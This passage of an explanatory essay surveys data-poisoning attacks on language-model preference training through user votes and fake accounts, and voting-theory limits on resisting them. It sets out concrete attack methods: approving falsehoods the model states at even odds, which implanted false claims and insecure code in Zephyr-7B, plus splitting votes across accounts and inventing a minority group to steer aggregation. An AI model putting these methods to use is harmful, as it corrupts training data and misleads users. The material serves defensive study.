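Hillel and colleagues allowed their attacker only to submit prompts and vote on responses, so a false claim can enter the training data only if the model produces it. The attacker therefore uses prompts that make the model about equally likely to state the falsehood or the truth, then approves the falsehood and rejects the truth. The even odds matter because the attacker would have nothing to approve if the model never stated the falsehood, and approval would hardly change the model's behaviour if it always did.

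In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 pieces of feedback. Of these, 200 (10%) came from the simulated attacker, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset and stood in for feedback from honest users. The training method, KTO, learns from individual approvals and rejections, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

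One set of false claims concerned animals that the researchers had invented. They asked the model to choose between a false statement about an animal and a statement that the animal did not exist. The model chose the falsehood 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time after the attack, or 65% if the attacker had included the test question in the prompts. When an attacker with privileged access wrote false answers directly into the training data, poisoning the same share of records, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time.

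Since there were two options, a score of 51% means that the model had gone from nearly always right to guessing. The damage was serious, but the model did not consistently treat the animal as real. The attack worked better with false financial news, where the model went from choosing the false headline 34% of the time to 81%. In every case, its results on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would probably miss the attack.

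The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000, it went back to its original answers about the animals and the news. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception. There, 200 poisoned records were enough to make the model include a known security flaw in 60% of its programs. The researchers suspect that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

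The training method also mattered. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. These rates are far below 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable to the KTO results.

If each account casts 20 votes, an attacker needs ten accounts to submit 200 poisoned records, and 250 accounts to submit the 5,000 behind the 16% result. A real attacker would probably need more, because developers don't train on every vote. If a company used one vote in fifty, the attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 200 into the training data, which would take 500 accounts. Commercial developers may also filter feedback in ways the researchers could not test, and their models are much larger than Zephyr.

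### Whether honest data dilutes the poison

A company with millions of users is fairly safe if an attacker needs a fixed *share* of the training data, but its size gives it little protection if the attacker needs a fixed *number* of records. There is evidence for both possibilities.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned records mattered more than their share of the data. When they mixed 100 poisoned records about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned records all push the model in the same direction, while clean records on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the attack.

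*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the clean data contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But these attacks targeted supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete answers. An attacker who supplies those answers has more control than one who can only vote.

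Theoretical work on preference data is less alarming. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave almost exactly as they wish. In their simplified setting, the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, even for an attacker who knows everything about the training process.

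The two findings are compatible if the attackers have different goals. The attacker in the theory wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole and so must outweigh all the honest data, while the attacker in the experiment wants to change the answer to one question that doesn't appear in the honest data. A false claim about a popular medicine would probably fall in between, since other users would ask about the medicine and approve correct answers. The attacker would have to outweigh those votes, but not the millions of votes about cooking or homework.

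Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated a minimum number of labels that an attacker must reverse in a fixed set of comparisons. This attacker is closer to a paid rater, who judges pairs the developer supplies and can lie about them. For a simplified form of DPO, the researchers proved that reversing one label changes the total push on the model by at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. If the honest data would push the model away from the attacker's goal with strength G, the attacker must reverse at least G / (2β) labels. With β = 0.1 and G = 40, that is 200 labels.

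G adds up the effects of all the comparisons, so it tends to grow with the dataset when honest raters agree. The formula gives only a minimum, which the attacker reaches if every reversed label pushes in exactly the right direction. A paid rater with one account may never receive suitable pairs. With ten accounts, the same person sees ten times as many pairs and can lie only about the most useful ones.

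## Why does weighting by rater reward extra accounts?

The standard Bradley–Terry calculation ignores who sent each comparison, so someone who submits a thousand comparisons has a hundred times the influence of someone who submits ten. A developer who wants the data to reflect the whole crowd may weight comparisons by rater instead. But the software can only weight accounts, and nearly every formula that takes influence away from busy accounts gives some of it to people who spread the same work over several accounts.

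### When splitting pays

Let w(n) be the total weight that an account receives for n comparisons. If a rater spreads n comparisons evenly over k accounts, each account receives w(n/k). Splitting pays when the k small accounts together outweigh the single large one:

$$k\,w(n/k) > w(n)$$

Dividing both sides by n shows that splitting an account increases the rater's total weight if the average comparison carries more weight in a small account than in a large one. This is true of every weighting that starts at zero and is strictly concave, meaning that each further comparison adds less than the one before, as with the square root. It is also true if every account gets the same total weight, because k accounts then get k times as much. A cap also rewards splitting once an account exceeds it, because a second account lets the comparisons above the cap count.

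Splitting makes no difference only if one account with n comparisons weighs as much as n accounts with one comparison each. This requires w(n) = n × w(1), so an account's weight must be proportional to its number of comparisons.

Suppose 100 raters submit 50 comparisons each, and one of them splits the 50 evenly among ten accounts. Under proportional weight, this rater's share stays at 1%. Under square-root weight, the other 99 raters each have a weight of √50, or 7.07, while the splitter has 10 × √5, or 22.4. The splitter's share is then 22.4 / (700 + 22.4), about 3.1%. With equal weight per account, the splitter holds 10 of the 109 accounts and has a 9.2% share.

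The table also includes a more extreme splitter, who submits one comparison from each of fifty accounts, and a busy rater, who submits 5,000 comparisons from one account. In every case, each of the other 99 raters submits 50 comparisons from one account.

| Weight of an account with n comparisons | 50 comparisons, one account | 50 comparisons, ten accounts | 50 comparisons, fifty accounts | 5,000 comparisons, one account |
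|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 1% | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Square root of n | 1% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| n, capped at 20 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Equal for every account | 1% | 9.2% | 34% | 1% |
| Square of n | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 99% |

Giving every account equal weight limits the busy rater to 1% of the influence, but someone with fifty accounts gets a third of it for an afternoon's work. If weight is proportional to the number of ratings, splitting work across accounts gains nothing, but the busy rater gets half the total weight. Squaring the number of ratings makes splitting reduce a rater's influence, but it gives the busy rater almost complete control. It also rewards merging accounts, since two raters who put their work into one account would double their combined weight.

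Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a more general version of this result for Bitcoin, where "miners" contribute computing power and share a reward. In their version, each miner's share can depend on every miner's contribution. They required that the shares be non-negative and add up to the full reward, that miners' names not affect their shares, that nobody gain by splitting, and that no group gain by pooling its power and dividing the proceeds in proportion. Only the proportional rule meets all these conditions. Influence over a dataset also adds up to 100%, so the theorem carries over if comparisons take the place of computing power.

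Computing power is expensive, whereas a careless rater can click through a comparison in a second. Proportional weight removes the reason to split a given amount of work across accounts, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing more work. A rater who submits 500 comparisons gets 9.2% of the influence, whether they use one account or ten.

### Reasons for weighting, and who does it

The main reason to weight by rater, despite the risk that people will split their ratings across several accounts, is that a few prolific raters could otherwise decide the result. In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) cite the fairness principle "one person, one unit force". Solidago is the software behind Tournesol, a site whose users compare YouTube videos. Each user can pull a video's score towards their own opinion with only limited force, however many comparisons they submit. Hoang and colleagues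 recognise that this invites fake accounts, and Tournesol gives larger voting rights to users it has reason to trust.

Published methods for training language models are simpler. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes current practice as averaging labellers' feedback with equal weights. In the paper's setting, every labeller judges the same pairs, so weighting labellers equally also weights comparisons equally. This description covers the training methods the paper cites, and a company could weight its raters unequally without publishing that it does.

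Some weighting also happens before the averaging. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI selected its InstructGPT labellers partly for agreement with its own researchers. This effectively gave everyone who failed the screening a weight of zero. A limit on tasks or votes per account is also a form of weighting, because anything above the limit gets zero weight.

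### Putting raters on one scale

Raters who give scores, instead of choosing a winner, use the scale in different ways. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scientific peer review, where some reviewers are harsh and others nearly always positive, so a paper's fate may depend on who reviews it. A common correction is to subtract the rater's average from each score, then divide by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. If a rater averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 10 counts as (10 − 6) / 2 = +2. If a rater averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1, a 10 counts as +1.

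A new account has no average yet, so the operator must decide how to interpret its first scores. Suppose the operator assumes that a new rater is typical, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A 10 from the generous rater then counts twice as much if it comes from a new account. Someone who has given 10 to every answer from one company gains even more, because another 10 from the old account equals that account's average and counts as 0, while a 10 from each new account counts as +2.

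The operator could instead rescale using each account's own scores from the start, but the attacker can choose those scores. An account that gives nine unimportant answers a 1 and the target a 10 has an average of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 2.7, so the target's rescaled score is +3. These gains are calculated from the rescaling formula, not measured in experiments. They apply to star ratings and sliders, but not to a plain choice between two answers, which has no scale to correct.

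Allouah and colleagues object to this kind of rescaling for another reason. Suppose one rater sees only excellent answers and another only poor ones. After centring, both raters' scores average zero, so the best of the poor answers ends up above the worst of the excellent ones. They proved that reasonable methods which rescale each rater separately can fail to recover the raters' preferences even when all the raters agree. Their own method finds a common scale by comparing raters on items that both have scored.

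Tournesol uses an adapted version. It takes its scale from the 100 most active users who meet a minimum level of trust, and adjusts everybody else's scores to match. A new account therefore can't set its own scale, but it can still add a vote. Allouah and colleagues guarantee that removing one voter changes any score by at most a chosen amount L, and that F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. The software counts each account as a voter, so one person with ten accounts can move a score by up to 10L.

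### Abandoning a bad record

A developer can also give more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past. In Hao and Duan's proposal, each labeller states how likely it is that one response is better than the other. The developer later learns from customers which response they preferred, and updates the labeller's weight:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

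Every labeller starts with a weight of 1, and α controls how quickly errors reduce it. Hao and Duan proved that labellers keep the most weight over time by reporting what they believe, so the rule is strategy-proof in their model. It isn't false-name-proof, because weights can only fall and a new account starts at 1.

With 100 labellers and 100 weekly rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.20. After 50 rounds, a good labeller with an average squared error of 0.1 has a weight of 0.36, and a poor one with an error of 0.3 has a weight of 0.04. If the poor labeller opens a new account, their weight returns to 1, which is 23 times their old weight and nearly three times the good labeller's. If they opened a new account every week, their weight would never fall below 1. All this is a deduction, because Hao and Duan assume a fixed set of labellers.

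One obvious fix, starting newcomers at the lowest current weight of 0.04, would keep accurate newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer exactly as accurate as the good labeller would lose the same percentage of weight each week, and so would have about an eighth of the good labeller's influence for as long as both stayed.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that newcomers must give something up wherever people can change their names freely. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2 points while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. Everybody can see the record attached to a name. If names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except recent cheats, and cheating brings no net gain. But if people can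 change their names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer.

People can prevent this by letting veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because an established name will be worth having later. Friedman and Resnick compare this to eBay, where a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. If a fraction *a* of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses *a* / (2 − *a*) of what full cooperation would earn. That is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% if a quarter do.

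Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than always distrusting newcomers. Distrusting them only after somebody has cheated would help little, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and newcomers would nearly always be under suspicion anyway.

The reasoning from this game also applies to rating answers, though the percentages don't. To deter bad raters from starting again, a new account must be worth less than an old one by at least as much as they would gain from doing so. An honest newcomer looks the same as a returning cheat, so both must accept the lower value.

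In the example with 100 raters, the developer might ignore each account's first 20 comparisons. Someone who splits 50 comparisons among ten accounts then gets no weight. But the busy rater with 5,000 comparisons still has 4,980 that count, so the developer may also want a cap of, say, 30 counted comparisons per account. Someone willing to do 500 comparisons would then get 1% of the influence from one account and 9.2% from ten, so splitting takes more work but still increases their influence. Ignoring the first 20 comparisons also gives no influence to an honest visitor who leaves after 15, which would be a serious loss on a public site where many people vote only a few times.

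Developers can also judge raters by their consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people give answers without having a real opinion, and suggest excluding or down-weighting responses that change when the same question is repeated. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

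An attacker with a definite aim would probably pass a consistency test, because they can give the same answer every time. If an attacker holds 10 of 100 accounts and the filter removes 30 hesitant honest raters, the attacker's share rises from 10% to about 14%. The test also can't detect inconsistency in an account that never sees a repeated question. Both points are deductions, because Ghafouri and colleagues studied honest confusion, not attacks.

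### Mistaking copies for reliable raters

Often a developer has no correct answers to check raters against. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the answers and the raters' reliability together. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, usually the majority's. It then measures how often each rater agrees with those answers, gives more weight to the raters who agree more, and works out the answers again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The method requires several raters to judge the same pair, so a developer who buys only one judgement per pair can't use it.

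The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so agreement between accounts raises their estimated reliability even if one person controls them all.

Suppose five honest raters answer many yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so a majority of the five is right 94% of the time. A sixth person then joins with four accounts, gives the same answer from all four, and is right half the time. A simplified version of the method, which picks one answer per question in each round, then runs as follows.

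A majority vote first sets provisional answers. The four copies win the vote unless all five honest raters oppose them, and the provisional answers are right 66% of the time. The copies agree with these answers 84% of the time, while the honest raters agree with them 66% of the time, so the copies look more reliable.

The standard weight for a rater with estimated accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.63 for each copy and 0.68 for each honest rater. The four copies have a combined weight of 6.5, against 3.4 for the five honest raters, so the copies now win every question.

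In the next round, the copies agree with the inferred answers 100% of the time and the honest raters agree half the time. The method now treats the copies as perfect and gives everyone else no weight. Its answers are right 50% of the time, which is worse than the majority vote it started from.

*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining labels from many imperfect sources, gives an even more lopsided example. Five identical sources are right 50% of the time, and five independent sources are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all the sources are independent estimates that the identical ones are 100% accurate and the others are 50% accurate.

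The model treats the copies' votes as independent, so it must account for their agreement. If the copies are always right and the five good sources are guessing, the copies' agreement is certain, and the good sources' votes have a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, per question. If the good sources are reliable and the copies are guessing, the copies' votes have the same 3.1% probability, but this must be multiplied by the 95% chance that all five good sources answered correctly, which gives 3.0%. The false explanation therefore fits each question slightly better, and over hundreds of questions the difference becomes overwhelming.

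Plain majority voting can also make honest raters look bad. In *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Yuan, Li and colleagues give an example with two honest workers and three fake accounts. One honest worker answers six questions correctly but appears to have got only two right, because the fake accounts outvote the honest workers on the other four. A fake account with mostly wrong answers appears to have got all six right.

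In experiments, the Dawid–Skene method does have some resistance to attack. In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) added malicious accounts to two real datasets, one on matching products and one on the mood of tweets. When a fairly small number of these accounts always gave the wrong answer, the method generally did better than majority voting because it estimated that they were unreliable. Its accuracy collapsed once they made up about 40% to 50% of all accounts. The four copies in the numerical example fall within that range, at 44% of the nine accounts.

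A more careful attacker needs fewer accounts. Tahmasebian and colleagues also tried accounts that answered truthfully except on a chosen set of tasks. The truthful answers raised overall accuracy, but Dawid–Skene was among the worst methods on the targeted tasks. Answering truthfully elsewhere had made the accounts look reliable, so their false answers carried more weight.

If four such accounts look 95% accurate, each has a weight of 2.9, for a total of 11.8. Five honest raters at 80% accuracy have a total weight of 6.9, so they would lose even if they all agreed, though they would win a simple majority vote.

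Shared mistakes are a problem even without an attacker. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge the same items, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth with a standard formula:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 votes. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while a majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid–Skene and other established methods closed at most 11% of that gap. One person's identical accounts have a correlation of 1, so the formula gives one vote in total, however many accounts there are.

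A developer can try to model these correlations. *Snorkel* describes a way to find pairs of sources that agree suspiciously often and avoid counting them twice. Modeling correlations is still unusual in work on human raters. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), most extensions of Dawid and Skene's method add details such as question difficulty but still assume independence. An attacker can also make the correlation harder to detect by having the accounts disagree on unimportant questions, or by having them answer the same questions only when those questions matter.

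A preference question may have no right answer, in which case the method treats raters as reliable if they are close to the consensus. It therefore gives less weight to an honest rater with unusual tastes and more weight to a block of accounts large enough to shift the consensus.

### Inventing a minority

Some methods are designed not to follow the majority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes one that sorts users into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's comparisons, then retraining each group's reward model on its members' comparisons. It then trains the AI system for whichever group is currently worst off. As a result, a minority that would always have been outvoted gets a model that serves it tolerably well.

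That last step gives a group of 30 people the same weight as a group of 3,000, just as weighting by rater gives every account the same weight. One person could therefore open enough accounts to form their own group and give them all the same strange preferences. This is a deduction from how the method works, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a model can give short answers, detailed answers, or answers that promote a food supplement. There are two real groups, and the attacker invents a third. The scores show how much each group likes each kind of answer.

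| | Short | Detailed | Promotes the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 real raters | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 real raters | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| The attacker's accounts | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Lowest score without the attacker | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Lowest score with the attacker | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Without the attacker, detailed answers are the best choice, because the less satisfied group still gives them a 5. Adding the attacker's group makes promoting the supplement the best choice, even though all 100 real raters like those answers least. If the model may mix the three kinds of answer, the best mix promotes the supplement in nearly half of its answers, compared with none when there is no attacker.

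The attacker can also exaggerate how strong the invented group's preferences are, because accounts that always vote the same way produce very wide gaps between scores. Depending on how the developer puts the groups on a common scale, the invented group may look far more dissatisfied than any real one.

The attacker must first get a separate group. The developer sets the number of groups in advance, and a handful of accounts with few comparisons may end up in an existing one. If the developer allows only two groups and the attacker's accounts take one, the method has to put all the real raters in the other. The 30 people who prefer detailed answers then lose their protection, because the 70 outnumber them in the merged group.

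The developer could require a minimum group size, such as 5% of all accounts. In a dataset with 100 honest raters, one person with six accounts would pass, while a real minority of four people would not.

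## Is there a voting rule under which extra accounts never help?

Such rules exist, but they hardly respond to how many people want each outcome. If a rule treats two options alike and extra accounts never help, an option with 100 votes against 1 has no better chance of winning than it would with 1 vote against 1, which is a coin flip. A developer can avoid coin flips by favouring one option in advance, but a single rater who prefers that option can then block all the others.

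### A choice between two options

Let p(a, b) be the chance that A wins when it has a votes and B has b. The rule can count accounts but can't see who controls them. Suppose at least one rater has voted for A. If another vote for A would raise A's chance, that rater could open an extra account and cast it. A false-name-proof rule must therefore satisfy

$$p(a+1,\,b) \le p(a,\,b) \quad \text{whenever } a \ge 1$$

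Participation requires that a supporter of A who has not yet voted can't lose by voting:

$$p(a+1,\,b) \ge p(a,\,b)$$

Both conditions hold only if the two sides are equal. Once A has one vote, further votes for A change nothing, and the same is true of B. So the result can depend only on whether each option has any votes. If both do, A's chance is 50%, because neutrality requires that swapping the options' names also swaps their chances.

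The rule's designer can still decide what happens when everyone agrees. The *unanimity rule* makes the most of this freedom. If all the votes are for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. Conitzer and Yokoo check case by case that a rater gains nothing from extra accounts under this rule. For a rater who prefers A, these are the chances that A wins:

| Votes from other raters | The rater stays away | One vote for A | Several votes for A |
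|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Only for A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only for B | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| For both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A voter never does worse by voting once than by not voting, and never does better by voting several times than by voting once. Using an extra account to vote for B would lower A's chance or leave it unchanged.

If 100 raters prefer A and one prefers B, the unanimity rule flips a coin. On average, 50.5 of the 101 raters get what they want, compared with 100 under majority rule. Dropping the participation requirement wouldn't help, because the first inequality alone prevents A from doing better with 100 votes than with one.

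Extra accounts are useless under the unanimity rule because a rater's first account already has as much power as any number of accounts would. One hostile rater with a single account can turn a certain win for A into a coin flip. Under majority rule, the same rater would need 100 accounts to force a tie.

### More than two options

Voting theorists already knew that strategy-proofness alone leaves few rules to choose from. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategy-proof rule involving chance is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets only one person affect the result or allows only two fixed options to win.

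Random dictatorship is a lottery of the first kind. It picks one ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a ballot matters only if it is picked, and an insincere one can then only hurt the person who cast it. Extra accounts do help, however, because each one adds a ballot to the draw. With 99 other raters, a person's chance of deciding the outcome is 1% with one account and 10% with eleven.

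Another strategy-proof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. As with ordinary majority rule, an extra account can help because it decides the outcome when the vote is tied.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every neutral rule that satisfies participation and is false-name-proof. All of them work as follows:

1. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
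2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to them.

These rules are safe because the votes don't affect which pair comes up, and extra accounts don't help once the choice is between two options. Conitzer's main result is that no other neutral rule has both properties.

An option can lose even if every voter ranks it first. Suppose everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, and the rule always uses the votes. A wins if it is in the drawn pair, which happens two times in three. Otherwise, B wins. A unanimous favourite would win only 20% of the time with ten options, and 1.6% of the time on a leaderboard of 129 AI models.

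Now suppose that 100 raters rank the three options A, B, C, and one ranks them B, A, C. A and B each win half the time, and C never wins. The rule can still reject an option that everyone ranks last, but it gives one person's favourite the same chance of winning as the favourite of 100 people.

### Why a copied vote can change nothing

Conitzer's theorem assumes that someone with several accounts can cast a different vote from each. Many real manipulators may do something simpler, such as refreshing a web page and clicking the same option again. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) examines whether better rules become possible if extra votes must copy the first.

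Under one definition, a voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by repeating their own vote, and *strongly* false-name-proof if nobody gains by adding any votes, whether or not they copy their own. Most other researchers use "false-name-proof" for the strong property. A rule that only stops copying may still be open to an attacker who varies the votes.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider rules that take rankings without ties and always pick a single winner without using chance. Their central proof is short. Suppose Ana has voted, perhaps along with other people, and the rule picks X. Then an account called Ben submits a ballot identical to Ana's, and the rule picks Y.

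- Ana might have opened Ben's account herself. If the rule is false-name-proof, she can't have gained by doing so, so she likes X at least as much as Y.
- Ben might be a real person. If the rule satisfies participation, he can't have lost by voting, so he likes Y at least as much as X.
- Ana and Ben have the same ranking, so Ana also likes Y at least as much as X.

Ana's ranking has no ties, so X and Y must be the same option. The rule has to discourage Ana from opening a second account without discouraging Ben from voting, even though the ballot could have come from either of them. The ballot therefore can't change the winner. The winner can depend on which rankings people submit, but not on how many people submit each one.

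It follows that the voters' names can't matter either. If Ben adds a ballot identical to Ana's, the result stays the same. Removing Ana's ballot then doesn't change the result either, because Ben's is still there. Ben has replaced Ana without affecting the result. By repeating this step, we can replace any group of voters with another group who hold the same rankings, so the rule is anonymous.

An anonymous rule that doesn't use chance can't also be neutral. Suppose three raters submit these rankings:

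- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the first ranking becomes the second, the second becomes the third, and the third becomes the first. The rule receives the same three ballots as before, so an anonymous rule must pick the same winner. A neutral rule must rename the winner along with the other options. Since every option gets a new name, no winner meets both requirements. The same construction works for any larger number of options, and with two options it is a tied vote.

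Therefore, no neutral rule without randomness is safe, even against people who only copy their own votes. Conitzer's theorem doesn't imply this, since it excludes rules that fail the stronger test. Bonifacio and Fioravanti point out that any rule that depends only on which rankings appear, not how often, is safe against copying.

The proof requires both participation and resistance to copying. A rule that follows one named expert whenever the expert votes, and otherwise keeps the current policy, satisfies participation but isn't anonymous. If the expert has no account, somebody else can open one in the expert's name and decide the outcome. Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention an impostor's profile on X as an example.

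### Choosing features one at a time

These results allow people to have any preferences at all. Some rules work better if preferences follow a pattern.

Suppose a developer asks raters which of three features a chatbot's answers should have: a joke, links, or a closing question. A rater's preferences are *separable* if adding a feature they like makes the answer better for them, and adding one they dislike makes it worse, whatever other features the answer has.

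Under separable preferences, the developer can hold a separate vote on each feature and include it if the number of raters who want it reaches a *quota*. If each rater could have only one account, many quotas would be strategy-proof, including a simple majority. But an earlier theorem, on which Bonifacio and Fioravanti build, shows that only two kinds of quota are possible if the rule must also be false-name-proof and able to produce every combination of features. Either one vote is always enough to include a feature, or including it always requires everyone's vote.

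This is because, by the argument about copied votes, any number of supporters must have the same effect as one, and likewise for opponents. When raters disagree about a feature, either the supporters must always win or the opponents must. A unanimity quota would leave links out if 999 raters wanted them and one did not, while a quota of one would put jokes in even if only one rater wanted them and 999 did not.

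The developer may use different quotas for different features, such as unanimity for links to outside websites and a single vote for a closing question. These rules resist extra accounts whether they cast identical votes or different ones.

Under another rule, extra accounts help only if the attacker can vary their votes. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a rule that first discards duplicate ballots and then includes a feature if it appears on more than half of the remaining ones. Suppose one rater wants only a joke, another wants only links, and a third wants no extra features. Each feature appears on at most one of the three ballots, so the rule includes none.

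The first rater gains nothing by voting for the joke again, because the rule discards the copy. But the rater could open two extra accounts, using one to ask for a joke and links and the other to ask for a joke and a closing question. Of the five different ballots, three now include the joke, two include links and one includes the question, so the rule adds only the joke, as the rater wanted. A developer who only removes duplicate ballots is open to the same trick.

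Real preferences may not be separable. A rater might enjoy a joke and appreciate a safety warning, but find the two together tasteless. Suppose this rater likes an answer with only a joke best, only a warning second best, and both least. Another rater wants only a warning. With a quota of one, if the first rater votes for the joke, the answer contains both. If the first rater doesn't vote, the answer contains only the warning. The first rater prefers that outcome, so participation fails.

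Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that if raters may have any preferences over combinations of features, no rule can be false-name-proof, satisfy participation, treat the features alike, allow every combination to win, and rely only on each rater's favourite combination. Some rules have all five properties when preferences are separable, but they also proved that allowing even one non-separable preference makes at least one of these rules lose a property. Other rules may still keep all five after that single addition.

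### Choosing a point on a scale

Suppose raters choose the length of an answer. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Choosing the median (middle) ideal is then strategy-proof. A rater who wants a longer answer than the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, because their ideal is already above it.

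Extra accounts can move the median. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) gives an example in which three people want the values 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 2. If the person who wants 1 opens two extra accounts, the reports become 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median falls to 1.

Todo and colleagues found every rule for this problem that is false-name-proof, anonymous and efficient, where efficient means that no other point would suit somebody better without suiting anyone worse. With n reports, the rule adds n − 1 fixed ballots at a point α that the designer chooses in advance, and takes the median of them all:

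$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \text{median}(x_1, \dots, x_n, \underbrace{\alpha, \dots, \alpha}_{n-1})$$

For each new account, the rule adds another fixed ballot at α, which offsets the account's pull on the median. The result is α if there are reports on both sides of it, and otherwise the report closest to α. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (2019) calls this the target rule.

Suppose α is 300 words, 99 raters want 600, and one wants 100. The target rule gives 300 words, while the ordinary median gives 600. If the one rater wants 400 instead, the target rule gives 400. The other 99 could have asked for 500 or 5,000 without changing either of the target rule's results.

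The distances between the result and each rater's ideal add up to 29,900 for 300 words, compared with 500 for the ordinary median. Todo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof rule can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case, where the total distance exceeds the best possible total by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of raters. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't remove this growth.

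False-name-proofness sacrifices less performance if the aim is to protect the worst-off rater. Always choosing the lowest report is false-name-proof, and it keeps the largest distance between any rater's preferred value and the chosen one to at most twice the smallest achievable. No strategy-proof rule can guarantee a lower ratio without using chance. A developer with this aim can therefore make extra accounts useless without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

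Conitzer and Yokoo wrote in 2010 that restricting preferences seemed to offer little hope, because even a choice between two options gives a bad result. The later theorems provide usable rules but don't remove this difficulty. If the scale has only two points, the target rule with α at the first point picks that point whenever anyone wants it. Likewise, a feature with a quota of one is included whenever anyone wants it. Both rules avoid coin flips by favouring one option in advance, so a single person who wants that option can defeat a large majority.

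### What this means for comparisons of AI answers

A comparison between two answers is a vote between two options, so the first argument in this section applies. It also works if the result is a score gap instead of a chance of winning. Suppose a rater who supports A wants A's score to be as far above B's as possible. If voting never hurts this rater and voting twice never helps, the gap must be the same whether A has one vote or a hundred, as long as B's votes stay the same.

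The Bradley–Terry model can't meet this condition because its scores depend on the number of wins, so every further vote for A raises A's score relative to the alternative. An honest rater who votes again from another account gains as much influence as from the first vote. A better way of fitting the scores can't fix this while they still depend on the number of wins.

Replacing the count with the unanimity rule would discard most of the information in the data. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability must be about 84% to produce the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers. Five raters would then be unanimous on 42% of pairs, and twenty raters on only 3%. With twenty raters, the developer would have to label the other 97% by tossing a coin, so hiring more raters would make the labels worse.

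### A median over raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried to make reward models resistant to lying by raters. In their setting, each of k raters judges n pairs of answers and wants the trained model to suit their own tastes. They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, such as length or politeness.

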